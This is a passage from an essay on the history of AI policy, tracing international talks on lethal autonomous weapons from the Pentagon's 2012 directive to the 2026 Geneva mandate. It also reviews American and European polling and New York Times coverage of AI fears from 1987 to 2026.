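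Both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, along with 27 others. They accepted that the most advanced AI might cause serious harm through misuse or "unintended issues of control", a phrase that EU lawmakers later put in the AI Act.

These statements do not seem to have displaced the priorities of 2017. DeepSeek's model put Chinese AI at the global frontier in early 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), roughly when the State Council had planned for China to lead in some technologies. Carnegie also found that China's leaders responded with new confidence and urged local governments to adopt AI faster. In April 2026 the analyst Kyle Chan told a US House committee that DeepSeek and Alibaba talked about building general AI, but Chinese policymakers were more interested in several other AI races.

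## Autonomous weapons, discussed before they existed

Governments opened formal international talks on autonomous weapons before the technology was fully in service. A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. No army was known to have one in the early 2010s, though some weapons were partly autonomous. The Royal Navy's Phalanx guns, for example, could fire at incoming missiles automatically while a human operator supervised, according to a statement that Stop Killer Robots reproduced.

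### The Pentagon's rules of 2012

The US Defense Department issued the first national policy on these weapons on 21 November 2012. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) is a directive to the armed forces, and does not apply to the CIA. It sorts weapons by how much they do without a person:

- A semi-autonomous weapon attacks targets that an operator has selected. It could use lethal force, but if it was on an unmanned craft and lost contact with its operator, it was not to pick new targets.
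- A human-supervised autonomous weapon picks its own targets while an operator watches and can stop it. Commanders could use one to defend bases, ships and vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, but not to select people as targets.
- An autonomous weapon with no supervisor could use only non-lethal means, such as electronic jamming, and only against equipment.

Anyone who wanted to go further needed approval from two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before the weapon entered service. If there was an urgent military need, the deputy secretary could waive most of the conditions for that approval, but not the legal review. Every weapon had to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

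Two days before the US Department of Defense issued its 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic called for a complete ban on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) described the directive as "in effect a moratorium", with waivers. Gubrud (2012), in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, thought it looked more like a "stony rejection" of a ban, because it presumed that the United States would develop and use such weapons. The text supports both readings. The directive forbade nothing outright, but it was early action because it required senior officials to approve a weapon that nobody had yet built.

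The restraint was voluntary, and it would lapse after ten years unless the Pentagon renewed it. Human Rights Watch doubted it would survive if other countries began to deploy autonomous weapons, and asked whether one operator in charge of a dozen weapons would count as an "appropriate" level of judgment. When the Department of Defense updated the directive in January 2023, it kept the phrase, and Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the department had missed a chance to explain what the phrase meant.

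### From the campaign to the expert group

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, began work in London on 23 April 2013. Its *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) called for a treaty against developing, producing or using such weapons. One member, the British group Article 36, expected that armies could deploy them within 20 years (*Media Advisory*, 2013). Besides the danger, there was a financial reason to hurry. Human Rights Watch had argued that once a country has paid for a technology, it may find it difficult to give up.

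Governments took up the subject in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty for banning or restricting weapons that cause excessive suffering or harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. Its members can add a protocol on a new kind of weapon, but they decide by consensus, so any one of them can block it. They held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

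AI and robotics researchers joined the discussion in July 2015 with an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute. They wrote that autonomous weapons were feasible "within years, not decades", and asked for a ban on offensive ones beyond meaningful human control. They mainly feared an arms race that would make the weapons cheap enough for terrorists and dictators to buy. Researchers could worry about small armed drones that hunt for people without sharing Nick Bostrom's fears about superintelligence. Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun both signed, though they later argued with each other in public about how dangerous superintelligence would be.

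On 16 December 2016 the convention's 123 members agreed to make the talks formal (Human Rights Watch, 2016). A Group of Governmental Experts would meet for ten days in 2017. Russia had said that it was too early for formal discussions but did not block them (Abramson, 2017, *Talks to Explore ‘Killer Robots’ Ban*). Campaigners were hopeful because earlier expert groups under the convention had led to binding protocols (Article 36, 2016, *States to start formal talks on killer robots in 2017*). Just Security was less hopeful, writing in the headline of *CCW Review Conference* that regulation "remains unlikely".

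### What "meaningful human control" means

Much of the argument in Geneva was about how much a person must decide. Richard Moyes of Article 36 explained the problem to British MPs in May 2016, when he gave evidence beside Owen Cotton-Barratt. The Ministry of Defence had promised that British weapons would always be under human control. Tania Mathias asked him why his group wanted to add the word "meaningful". The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee recorded his answer, which was a series of cases:

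1. A person chooses one particular object, and the weapon strikes that object.
2. A person chooses a type of object and an area, and the weapon strikes objects of that type within the area.
3. A person sends out a weapon with a broad set of target types to search a wide area for a long time. The commander who launched it can no longer predict where it will strike.

Moyes said that all of these were fairly close to weapons that already existed. A government could truthfully claim "human control" in every case, since a person always starts the attack. The extra word was meant to make governments say how far along the series they would go. He called it "a political policy device" and did not claim that it settled the question. He thought a person should specify the target, which might be a group of objects, but that there had to be some limit on what counted as one target.

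The boundary matters because the law of war requires a commander to judge, before an attack, whether the likely harm to civilians is out of proportion to the military gain. A commander can make that judgment for a few vehicles parked together. If the vehicles are scattered across several towns and the weapon moves from one to the next, the commander cannot know who will be beside each of them when it arrives. A military that treats the whole operation as a single attack replaces many judgments with one. Moyes thought this would stretch "the structural fabric of the law itself".

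### Britain's case against new rules

In November 2015 the British government told the meeting in Geneva that, given the uncertainties in the debate, it was "not convinced of the value of creating additional guidelines or legislation". The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee reported that the government thought the law of war, which already applied to every weapon, was the right framework for judging autonomous weapons too.

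This view had considerable merit. An attack that fails to distinguish soldiers from civilians is illegal whether a person or a machine carries it out, and lawmakers who write rules for a weapon that does not exist may describe the wrong weapon. Autonomy might also save lives. Moyes himself accepted that computers and sensors could make force more accurate, and said he would struggle to object to a weapon that switched itself off when it detected a red cross on a nearby vehicle.

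He replied that countries already interpreted the law of war differently, and would differ even more over machines it was not written for. He argued that a specific rule would hold countries to the same standard, and that companies and researchers would know which work to avoid. Cotton-Barratt, who was less sure, suggested that letting machines decide to take lives might be "a natural bright line", worth keeping even if crossing it looked beneficial in the short term.

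British ministers promised to keep people in control of weapons, but the law they considered sufficient did not clearly require that. If they meant the promise, a binding rule would have constrained Britain little and would have held other countries to the same standard. The best reason to refuse was that nobody had agreed on the wording, and a careless definition might have outlawed Phalanx guns along with the weapons that worried people.

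### What the killer robot did for the debate

The campaign began outside the Houses of Parliament, where a life-size talking robot stood beside a professor of robotics and a Nobel Peace Prize winner. Conor Fortune wrote in *Killer Robots in the Cross-hairs of New NGO Campaign* that the scene had "all the trappings of a sci-fi film".

The robot was very effective at getting attention. By November 2013, seven months after the launch, the convention's members had agreed to hold their first meeting on autonomous weapons. The robot was only part of the reason, because the campaign also had experienced lawyers and lobbyists, and modelled itself on the successful campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions. But few subjects in AI policy came with a picture that a minister could understand immediately, and none of the others reached a treaty forum so quickly.

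Critics of the image say it draws attention to humanoid machines and away from the software that chooses targets. None of the weapons Moyes described needed to look like a person. He told MPs he was worried about computers, sensors and algorithms. He was especially worried about systems that sort people into targets and non-targets by their appearance or behaviour, which he called "reducing people to data points". Software can do that sorting without firing anything. It can give a list of names to an officer, who then orders the strikes.

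In April 2024 the magazine *+972* reported that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack. The army disputed the account and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the report is right, a person approved every strike but exercised very little judgment. The strikes involved no robots, and a ban on weapons that act without human intervention would probably not have covered them.

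The campaigners were aware of this. In 2013 Human Rights Watch already counted a weapon as fully autonomous if its human supervision was too limited to be effective. That definition covers carelessly supervised weapons but not a program that only recommends whom to attack. The image made the talks easier to start but may have made their subject too narrow.

### The ban on blinding lasers

Campaigners had a precedent for banning a weapon in advance. In October 1995, members of the same convention adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies had used such weapons in war. The protocol took effect in 1998. The United States had opposed a ban until shortly before the agreement.

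The protocol's narrow scope helps explain why it passed. Armies could keep the lasers that measure distances and guide bombs, and the ban does not apply when a lawful use of those lasers happens to blind someone. The powerful states gave up only one kind of weapon, which they had decided they could do without.

Autonomy is much harder to separate from the rest of a weapon. A software change could let a drone fire without a pilot's approval for each shot, and an inspector who examined the airframe would see no difference. Autonomy is also more valuable, because radio jamming can cut a drone off from its pilot, which gives an army a strong reason to let the drone finish the attack alone. The laser ban shows that governments can forbid a weapon before anyone uses it, even under a consensus rule, but the major powers had to be willing to do without it.

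### What governments had agreed by 2026

By the end of 2019 the members in Geneva had endorsed guiding principles, the first of which is that the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association reported that they could not agree to start work on a legal instrument. In 2023 they told the expert group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which let governments take part without accepting that the result would be binding (CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties, 2025).

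The group did make progress on definitions. In the December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text*, the experts provisionally described an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. They added that no part of the text was agreed until all of it was. According to the peace organisation WILPF, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from over 40 to over 70 at the March 2026 session.

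The members met again in November 2026 to decide what to do with it. Most of them wanted a binding agreement, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that the existing law of war already covered the technology, as Britain had in 2015 (JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). Early on 21 November, all 128 members agreed to "elaborate" an international instrument over the next two years. The conference's president told reporters that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The members will decide at the end whether the text will be binding.

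The president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026). Both descriptions are fair, but the legal position is the same as in 2012. The general law of war binds armies that use autonomous weapons, and no global treaty deals specifically with them.

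Armies have moved faster. In 2021 UN investigators described attack drones in Libya that operators had programmed to strike without a data link, though they did not establish whether the drones had killed anyone while operating autonomously. In November 2026 the director of the campaign told AFP that autonomous weapons technology, "including AI in the targeting cycle", was already on the battlefield.

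In September 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the American military's twelfth combatant command, one of the headquarters that direct its operations (Peniston, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, 2026). Two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for firming up the plan (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). In July of that year, Tan had observed that Americans were still arguing about what an autonomous weapon is (*The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, 2026).

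Governments discussed autonomous weapons early, but the only early restraints were rules such as the Pentagon's, which a country can relax by itself. The states in Geneva accepted that the weapons were coming and spent years on the details of how people might control them. They failed to agree on restraints because some of the states best able to build the weapons did not want to rule them out, and each of those states had a veto. Their reluctance probably grew as the weapons became more useful, much as Human Rights Watch had feared in 2013.

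The early start still helped governments that want a treaty, because they now have a draft definition and dozens of allies, which would have taken years to assemble. But the campaign had asked for a ban before the weapons arrived. If the experts finish on time, governments will choose between a binding text and a voluntary one in 2028, fifteen years after they first agreed to talk.

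## What the public thought, in polls and newspapers

In the spring of 2015, while diplomats were still meeting informally in Geneva about autonomous weapons, the Monmouth University Poll asked Americans about armed drones that would tell combatants from bystanders and decide which buildings to attack. Fifty-four per cent called them a bad idea. The poll is the earliest of the 45 high-quality American surveys listed in AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022). Only six of the 45 date from 2015 to 2018, so officials had few such surveys to consult on what voters thought about AI.

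### Who was worried in 2015

Monmouth polled 1,005 adults by telephone between 30 March and 2 April 2015, five months after Musk's remark about summoning the demon. Seventy per cent had heard of AI, but only 12 per cent had heard a lot about recent developments, and 35 per cent had heard nothing about them. Interviewers told respondents that AI meant machines reasoning and making decisions much as people do, or computers "being able to think for themselves". That description is closer to general AI than to anything on sale that year, so most respondents were judging a machine that did not exist, although 61 per cent owned a phone or other device that could recognise speech.

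Forty-two per cent of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good to society, 11 per cent expected more good than harm, and 43 per cent expected about equal amounts. Seventy-two per cent thought that machines able to think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy. Forty-four per cent were worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race (16 per cent very worried and 28 per cent somewhat worried), while 55 per cent were not too worried or not worried at all.

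The answers varied a good deal with education:

| Share of each group, 2015 | High school or less | Some college | College graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard of AI | 59% | 70% | 86% |
| Expected more harm than good | 47% | 44% | 31% |
| Expected harm to jobs and the economy | 75% | 73% | 65% |
| Expected harm to quality of life | 64% | 48% | 44% |
| Very or somewhat worried about human existence | 54% | 45% | 28% |

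Graduates were almost as pessimistic as everyone else about jobs. The largest gap was over human survival, which people with a high-school education or less were nearly twice as likely as graduates to worry about.

The poll does not support the idea that graduates worried less because they knew more about AI. Among people who had heard a lot about recent developments, 44 per cent were worried about a threat to human existence, compared with 42 per cent of those who had heard a little and 47 per cent of those who had heard nothing. Well-informed people were more divided, being more likely than average both to be very worried (19 per cent) and to be not worried at all (35 per cent). Graduates may have worried less for another reason, such as having secure jobs or trusting scientists, but Monmouth did not ask about either.

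Whatever its cause, the gap matters for what officials heard, because nearly all the people who wrote and advised on AI policy were graduates. If their friends and colleagues resembled other graduates, about one in four of those friends and colleagues shared the worry, compared with more than half of people who had not gone to college.

### The same question in 1987, 2015 and 2023

Monmouth had borrowed its question about good and harm from a 1987 survey by the firm Cambridge Reports. Monmouth asked it again in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, in a telephone poll of 805 adults. The question begins "If computer scientists really were able to develop computers with artificial intelligence" and is about the effect this would have on society as a whole.

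| | 1987 | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More good than harm | 20% | 11% | 9% |
| More harm than good | 39% | 42% | 41% |
| About equal amounts | 29% | 43% | 46% |
| Had heard a lot about recent developments | no figure | 12% | 35% |

The share expecting more harm than good hardly changed in 36 years. Between 1987 and 2015, optimism fell by almost half, the share choosing the middle answer grew, and pessimism barely rose. Some of the middle answer's growth may come from people who had no opinion in 1987, since the three answers for that year add up to only 88 per cent.

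The lack of change in opinion after 2015 is more surprising. In 2015, 33 per cent of people who had heard a lot about AI expected it to do more harm than good, compared with 51 per cent of those who had heard nothing, so one might have expected opinion to improve as awareness spread. By 2023 almost three times as many people had heard a lot about AI, and 60 per cent had heard of ChatGPT or something like it.

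The expected improvement is small, however. If people at each level of awareness had answered in 2023 as people at that level did in 2015, the share expecting more harm would have fallen from 42 to 38 per cent, and the share expecting more good would have risen from 11 to 13 per cent. The Monmouth University Poll had a margin of error of 5.7 percentage points in 2023, so it could have missed a change of that size.

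The wording of the question probably also kept the answers steady. In 2023 interviewers still asked what would happen if scientists "really were able" to develop AI, which implied that nobody had yet done so. People who had recently used a chatbot had little reason to change their answer about a hypothetical machine. News about AI was also mixed. Sixty-five per cent of respondents thought it very likely that students would cheat with programs like ChatGPT, and 78 per cent thought it would be bad for AI to write news articles. People who learned about AI from stories about such uses had reasons to keep a low opinion of it or choose the middle answer.

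The share of Americans worried that AI could threaten human existence rose from 44 to 55 per cent, and the share who were very worried rose from 16 to 25 per cent. Sampling error can't easily explain an 11-point increase. As in 2015, people who followed the news closely were about as worried as people who did not. But Americans were no more likely than before to expect AI to do more harm than good. The two answers are compatible, because a person can expect a technology to do as much good as harm in ordinary life and still think it carries a small chance of catastrophe.

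### What a worried answer meant

Pollsters count people as worried if they pick that word from a list read out over the telephone. In 2015, almost half of the Americans who had heard nothing about recent developments in AI said they were worried that it might threaten the human race. Only 2 per cent said they did not know, so many of them must have formed their opinion during the call.

The earlier questions may have influenced respondents' answers about the threat to human existence. Immediately before that question, Monmouth's interviewers had read out five possible uses of AI, including armed drones and machines in charge of safety at a nuclear power plant. Respondents who had just pictured both were probably readier to agree that AI could be dangerous. The question was also about a threat that AI might "eventually" pose, with no date given, so someone who agreed with Rodney Brooks that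 such machines were centuries away could still have said they were somewhat worried.

Comparing the fear of robots and AI with other fears gives a better idea of how strong it was. In October 2015 Chapman University in California published a survey in which about 1,500 adults rated 88 fears from 1 (not afraid) to 4 (very afraid), according to Nextgov's *Americans Are More Afraid of Robots Than Death* (2015). Good Morning America reported that 23.9 per cent feared robots, 22.2 per cent feared AI and 21.9 per cent feared dying. These figures support the headline, but more people feared public speaking (28.4 per cent) and reptiles (33 per cent).

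In Chapman University's *America's Top Fears 2015* (2015), technology ranked second among categories of fear, behind man-made disasters such as terrorist attacks. The technological fears near the top of the list were cyberterrorism and the tracking of personal data by companies and the government, and the ranking had little to do with intelligent machines. Obama, too, was more worried about hackers than about machines taking over.

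In June 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults about 15 possible global risks. Each person considered five of them, and estimated how likely each was within ten years and how much damage it would do. According to *General attitudes toward AI*, a chapter of Zhang and Dafoe's GovAI report, respondents rated AI among the less likely and less damaging risks. They rated natural disasters, cyberattacks and extreme weather as both more likely and more damaging.

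That result seems inconsistent with another from the same survey. When Zhang and Dafoe asked about high-level machine intelligence, defined as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person, 12 per cent thought the outcome would be extremely bad, possibly human extinction. A further 22 per cent thought it would be bad on balance, and the typical respondent thought such machines slightly more likely than not to arrive within ten years. Zhang and Dafoe suggested that people might expect the machines to arrive soon but do damage only later, or might not regard AI as a large global risk. Respondents may also not have connected the answers, because nobody had asked them to before.

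The 2015 figures are still useful. Respondents distinguished between uses of AI, with 76 per cent approving of intelligent machines for dangerous work such as coal mining and 65 per cent objecting to robotic nurses that decide when to give medicine. They seem to have objected to machines making decisions on which somebody's life depends, and Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested a similar limit to British MPs. A worried answer in 2015 is good evidence of a cautious first reaction to powerful machines, but poor evidence that the person had thought about superintelligence, expected it soon or wanted the government to drop something else to deal with it.

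### Opinion on regulation in 2017 and 2018

Other American polls gave very different impressions of the public mood. In 2017 the polling company Morning Consult asked 2,200 people online whether AI was humanity's greatest existential threat, and 50 per cent agreed, which looks far more alarming than Monmouth's result. Many of them were probably agreeing only that AI could be dangerous, not that it was a greater threat than nuclear war, because people tend to agree with statements that pollsters put to them, particularly on subjects they have not thought about. In the same poll 51 per cent supported AI research, and slightly more people called AI safe than unsafe.

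Later that year, Gallup and Northeastern University surveyed 3,297 people by post and got a much more favourable result, with 79 per cent saying that AI was having a positive effect on their lives. The difference again lies mainly in what people had in mind. Gallup asked about AI already in use, such as navigation apps and music recommendations, while Monmouth asked about machines that think for themselves. Even so, 73 per cent of Gallup's respondents expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created. In 2018 a Brookings survey that made it easy to answer "unsure" found that 32 per cent thought AI was a threat to humans and 24 per cent thought it was not. AI Impacts lists all these results together, and anyone who read only one of them in 2018 could have concluded that Americans were afraid of AI, pleased with it or undecided.

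The fullest survey of the period is Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They gave respondents a short definition of AI and five examples of its use, such as translation or diagnosing disease, then asked what they thought of developing it further. Forty-one per cent supported development, 22 per cent opposed it, and the rest were neutral or did not know. The examples were all useful things that already existed, which probably raised support. Support was again higher among people with more education (57 per cent of college graduates, against 29 per cent of people with a high-school education or less) and higher incomes. It was also higher among men and people who had written computer programs. Zhang and Dafoe thought that people whose jobs were easier to automate might have less reason to be enthusiastic.

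Eighty-two per cent agreed that AI or robots "require careful management", and 6 per cent disagreed. The researchers randomly assigned people to be asked about AI, robots or both, and the wording made no measurable difference. People would probably agree with this statement about almost any technology, so the large majority is weak evidence that they wanted regulation. The White House report of 2016 could have made the same statement, and so could the businesses that lobbied against new rules. Morning Consult asked a more specific question, and 71 per cent said there should be national regulations on AI, but they did not have to say what the rules should cover or what they would give up to have them.

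People were also unsure who should manage AI. Only 26 per cent had at least a fair amount of confidence in the federal government to manage it in the public's interest, while 41 per cent had that much confidence in technology companies. Facebook was the exception, with the lowest rating of all. An American politician who proposed a new agency in 2018 would have been offering something voters wanted, but only a minority of them trusted the government to manage AI.

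In a 2017 survey of EU residents, Zhang and Dafoe report, 88 per cent agreed that robots and AI needed careful management, slightly more than in the United States. Sixty-seven per cent of European men and 54 per cent of European women had a positive view of AI. Forty per cent of people who usually had trouble paying their bills had a negative view, compared with 27 per cent of those who rarely or never had trouble. Fewer than half of EU residents had heard, read or seen anything about AI in the previous year, so the European Parliament was responding to little popular demand when it asked for a law on robots in February 2017.

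More people in Britain feared AI than had heard of machine learning. In 2015 the British Science Association announced that one in three people believed the rise of AI was a threat to humanity. In 2017 only 9 per cent had heard of machine learning, according to research commissioned by the Royal Society.

### Thirty years of *The New York Times*

Newspapers offer a longer record than polls do. Ethan Fast, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft used it to look for trends that no pollster had tracked. Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, analysed everything that *The New York Times* published between January 1986 and the middle of 2016, more than three million articles. They worked as follows:

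1. They searched the articles for paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and found more than 8,000.
2. They paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to read the paragraphs. Three people read each one.
3. Each reader judged whether the paragraph was really about AI, and rated its view of AI's future on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic.
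4. The reader also ticked any hopes or concerns in the paragraph from a list. The hopes included better healthcare and easier work, and the concerns included lost jobs, military uses and loss of control.
5. Fast and Horvitz combined the paragraphs into articles, and worked out for each year what share of the articles on AI expressed each hope or concern.

Coverage of AI fell after 1987, when the field entered a slump known as an AI winter, and reached its lowest point in 1995. It rose steeply from late 2009. Throughout the thirty years studied, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one.

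The fears changed more than the general mood. Concern that AI was not making enough progress peaked in 1988 and later faded, while concern about jobs rose sharply. The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled from the 1980s, and there were now many more AI articles, so readers' exposure to the idea grew by much more than that. The warnings of 2014 and 2015 contributed to this rise, and one 2015 article explained what "people like Mr. Musk and Mr. Hawking" were worried about. But the rise had begun earlier, and in 2009 the newspaper had already reported that computer scientists were debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control.

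The figures for individual fears are rougher than the one for general mood. Loss of control came up only 231 times in thirty years, so a few articles could change the figure for a single year. To avoid missing cases, Fast and Horvitz counted a concern as present if even one of the three readers marked it. They checked this rule against their own reading for one concern, military uses, and found that about a fifth of the paragraphs it picked out did not express that concern. Readers may have been more or less accurate with the other concerns, but an error that stays about the same from year to year would not produce a rising trend.

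It is harder to tell whether a newspaper reflects what the public thinks. Fast and Horvitz trained a program on their results and ran it on five years of Reddit comments about AI, where mentions of losing control also rose. This helps, but Reddit's users were hardly typical of the public either. Fast and Horvitz also thought that opinion polls matched their finding of more optimism than pessimism, but in the 2015 Monmouth poll pessimists outnumbered optimists by almost four to one.

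The study's measure of optimism explains much of this conflict. Fast and Horvitz counted a report of a technical breakthrough as optimistic about the future of AI, but a person can believe such a report and dread the result. Technology reporters also write mainly about new products and discoveries, and their sources are often the people who made them. The study is therefore good evidence of what educated Americans, including officials in Washington, were reading about AI in 2016. They read mostly about progress, though a growing minority of articles dealt with jobs and control. The study is much weaker evidence of what the general public thought.

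### The influence of fiction

Experts often complained that science fiction distorted the debate about AI. Rob Buckingham made this complaint at Westminster, and the opponents of electronic personhood made it in Brussels. Fiction did supply the vocabulary for that debate. When Fast and Horvitz listed their concerns, they explained loss of control by referring to Skynet and the film *Ex Machina*, because that was the quickest way to make the idea clear.

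The best-known research on the question comes from Stephen Cave and his colleagues at Cambridge. For *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal surveyed a representative sample of the British public. A quarter thought that AI meant robots, while 42 per cent could give a plausible definition. The researchers then described eight common stories about AI, four hopeful, such as machines making life easier, and four frightening, such as machines becoming more powerful than people. Only the story about an easier life produced more excitement than concern. Even the promise of much longer lives made more people anxious than excited.

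American answers also fit the idea that people picture AI as it appears in films. In 2018 Zhang and Dafoe showed respondents ten products and asked which used AI. Sixty-four per cent picked social robots and 63 per cent picked virtual assistants, both of which talk. Most people did not pick Google Search, Google Translate or Netflix recommendations, although all three used AI. They may also have answered this way because people tend to stop calling a technology AI once it becomes commonplace.

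It is much harder to show that fiction caused the fear. People who are already uneasy about machines may remember the films that match their unease, and a survey taken at a single time cannot show which came first. The newspaper record is ambiguous too. The link between AI and the keyword "science fiction" was strongest in the early 1990s, long before concern about losing control rose sharply, yet discussion of AI in fiction also grew over the thirty years. The most common fear, losing work to machines, can arise without any influence from films, and it scored higher in Chapman's survey than fear of either robots or AI.

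Fiction may have affected how seriously officials took the worry more than how many people had it. Graham Stringer had apologised for raising *Terminator* at Westminster, and officials could just as easily associate the film with a voter who told a pollster they worried about intelligent machines, whether or not that voter had seen it.

### How opinion changed by 2026

American polls about AI became far more frequent after ChatGPT, but few can be compared with polls from the mid-2010s. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* and found too few good studies that repeat the same questions over time. They also warned against assuming that findings from America and Europe hold elsewhere, since people in China and India are often more positive about AI.

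Three polls from the first half of 2026 show how much results depend on the question asked. Gallup and Bentley University asked about AI's effect on society and included a middle option. Quinnipiac University asked about AI's effect on people's day-to-day lives and offered only good or harm as answers. The Pew Research Center asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more excited or more concerned.

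| Poll in 2026 | Negative answer | Middle answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, March | 55% | not offered | 34% |
| Gallup and Bentley, May | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Pew, June | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Most of the gap between Monmouth's 11 per cent for "more good than harm" in 2015 and Quinnipiac's 34 per cent in 2026 arose because Quinnipiac offered no middle answer, so the figures don't show that optimism tripled. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared these three surveys with two more and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five.

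Changes within a single series are more reliable. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the share expecting more harm than good rose from 44 per cent in April 2025 to 55 per cent in March 2026. Much of the rise probably came from people making up their minds, since optimism fell only from 38 to 34 per cent and fewer people declined to give an opinion (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026, trend tables). In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the equivalent share rose from 31 to 39 per cent in a year, but it had already been 40 per cent in 2023. Quinnipiac began asking later than Gallup, when opinion of AI was unusually good, so the decline that followed looks newer than it was. Gallup's question, with its three answers, is also the closest to Monmouth's, and its 2026 result is within three points of the results for 1987, 2015 and 2023.

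Pew's surveys show more clearly that opinion of AI worsened. In 2021, 37 per cent of respondents were more concerned than excited and 18 per cent were more excited than concerned, a ratio of about two to one. By 2026 the ratio was more than five to one. Pew had shortened the question's introduction by then, dropping the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs", but such a small change is unlikely to explain the whole shift.

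The pattern by age has reversed. In 2015 adults under 35 were the least likely to expect AI to do more harm than good, with 33 per cent saying so, compared with 47 per cent of people aged 55 and over. In 2026 Gallup found that 47 per cent of adults under 30 expected more harm, up from 27 per cent in 2024 and well above the national average. Young adults were also the most pessimistic about work in Quinnipiac's March poll, in which 81 per cent of those born between 1997 and 2008 thought AI would reduce the number of job opportunities, compared with 70 per cent of all adults.

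People remained less afraid for themselves. In the same poll, 30 per cent of employed Americans were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, up from 21 per cent a year earlier. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported a similar rise in Gallup's polling, from 20 to 27 per cent.

Fear for human survival seems to have grown most. In September 2026, 73 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and 38 per cent were very concerned. Monmouth's corresponding figures were 44 and 16 per cent in 2015, and 55 and 25 per cent in 2023. The two pollsters' figures are not directly comparable, because Quinnipiac's "concerned" is milder than Monmouth's "worried", and it is easier to be concerned about something that "could potentially" happen. Quinnipiac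 University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also followed news reports about AI agents that had gone rogue. Monmouth found a rise using identical wording in both years, so the direction of the change is clear, but nobody can say how much of the 29-point difference between 2015 and 2026 reflects a real change in opinion.

Two surveys from 2023 show how much the way such questions are asked can change the answer. In March the research firm Public First asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction within a hundred years and gave them six options, and the median answer was 1 per cent. In June the think tank Rethink Priorities asked for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median was 15 per cent. The gap is too large to be explained by a change in public opinion over three months.

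Poll results also depend on how pollsters find people. Gallup, Pew and Quinnipiac choose whom to approach at random. Many other pollsters use panels that anyone can join, and some members answer carelessly or for fun. Roser cites one such poll in which 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a random sample, the figure was 3 per cent. YouGov, which carried out Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, also relies on volunteers, though it selects and weights them to resemble the population. The survey's results are therefore less reliable than Monmouth's from 2015, even though it covered twice as many people.

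### Did any politician have a reason to respond?

The number of people who hold an opinion usually matters less to an elected politician than the number who will vote on it. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, without suggesting any answers. In July 2026, 28 per cent named the government or poor leadership, 12 per cent immigration and 11 per cent the cost of living. The category for the advance of computers and technology got less than half a per cent, compared with 1 per cent in April, its highest that year (Gallup, 2026).

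Even when almost three quarters of Americans said they were concerned about AI and human survival, hardly anyone thought of AI first when asked what was wrong with the country. More people are very unlikely to have done so in 2015, when the technology was less familiar and the worry less common. Also in 2023, 71 per cent of people told Rethink Priorities that they worried about AI in their daily lives "only a little bit" or "not at all".

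Politicians in the mid-2010s were therefore free to act on AI, but the public was not pressing them to. Morning Consult found that 71 per cent supported national regulation, which suggests that a cautious law would have offended few voters. It would not have won many votes either, since people who had barely heard of AI were not going to choose a candidate because of it. Companies and researchers did care a great deal, and most of those who wrote to the White House in 2016 wanted no broad regulation. Zhang and Dafoe observed in 2019 that public opinion had not shaped much of the discussion of AI among technologists and policymakers, though they expected this to change.

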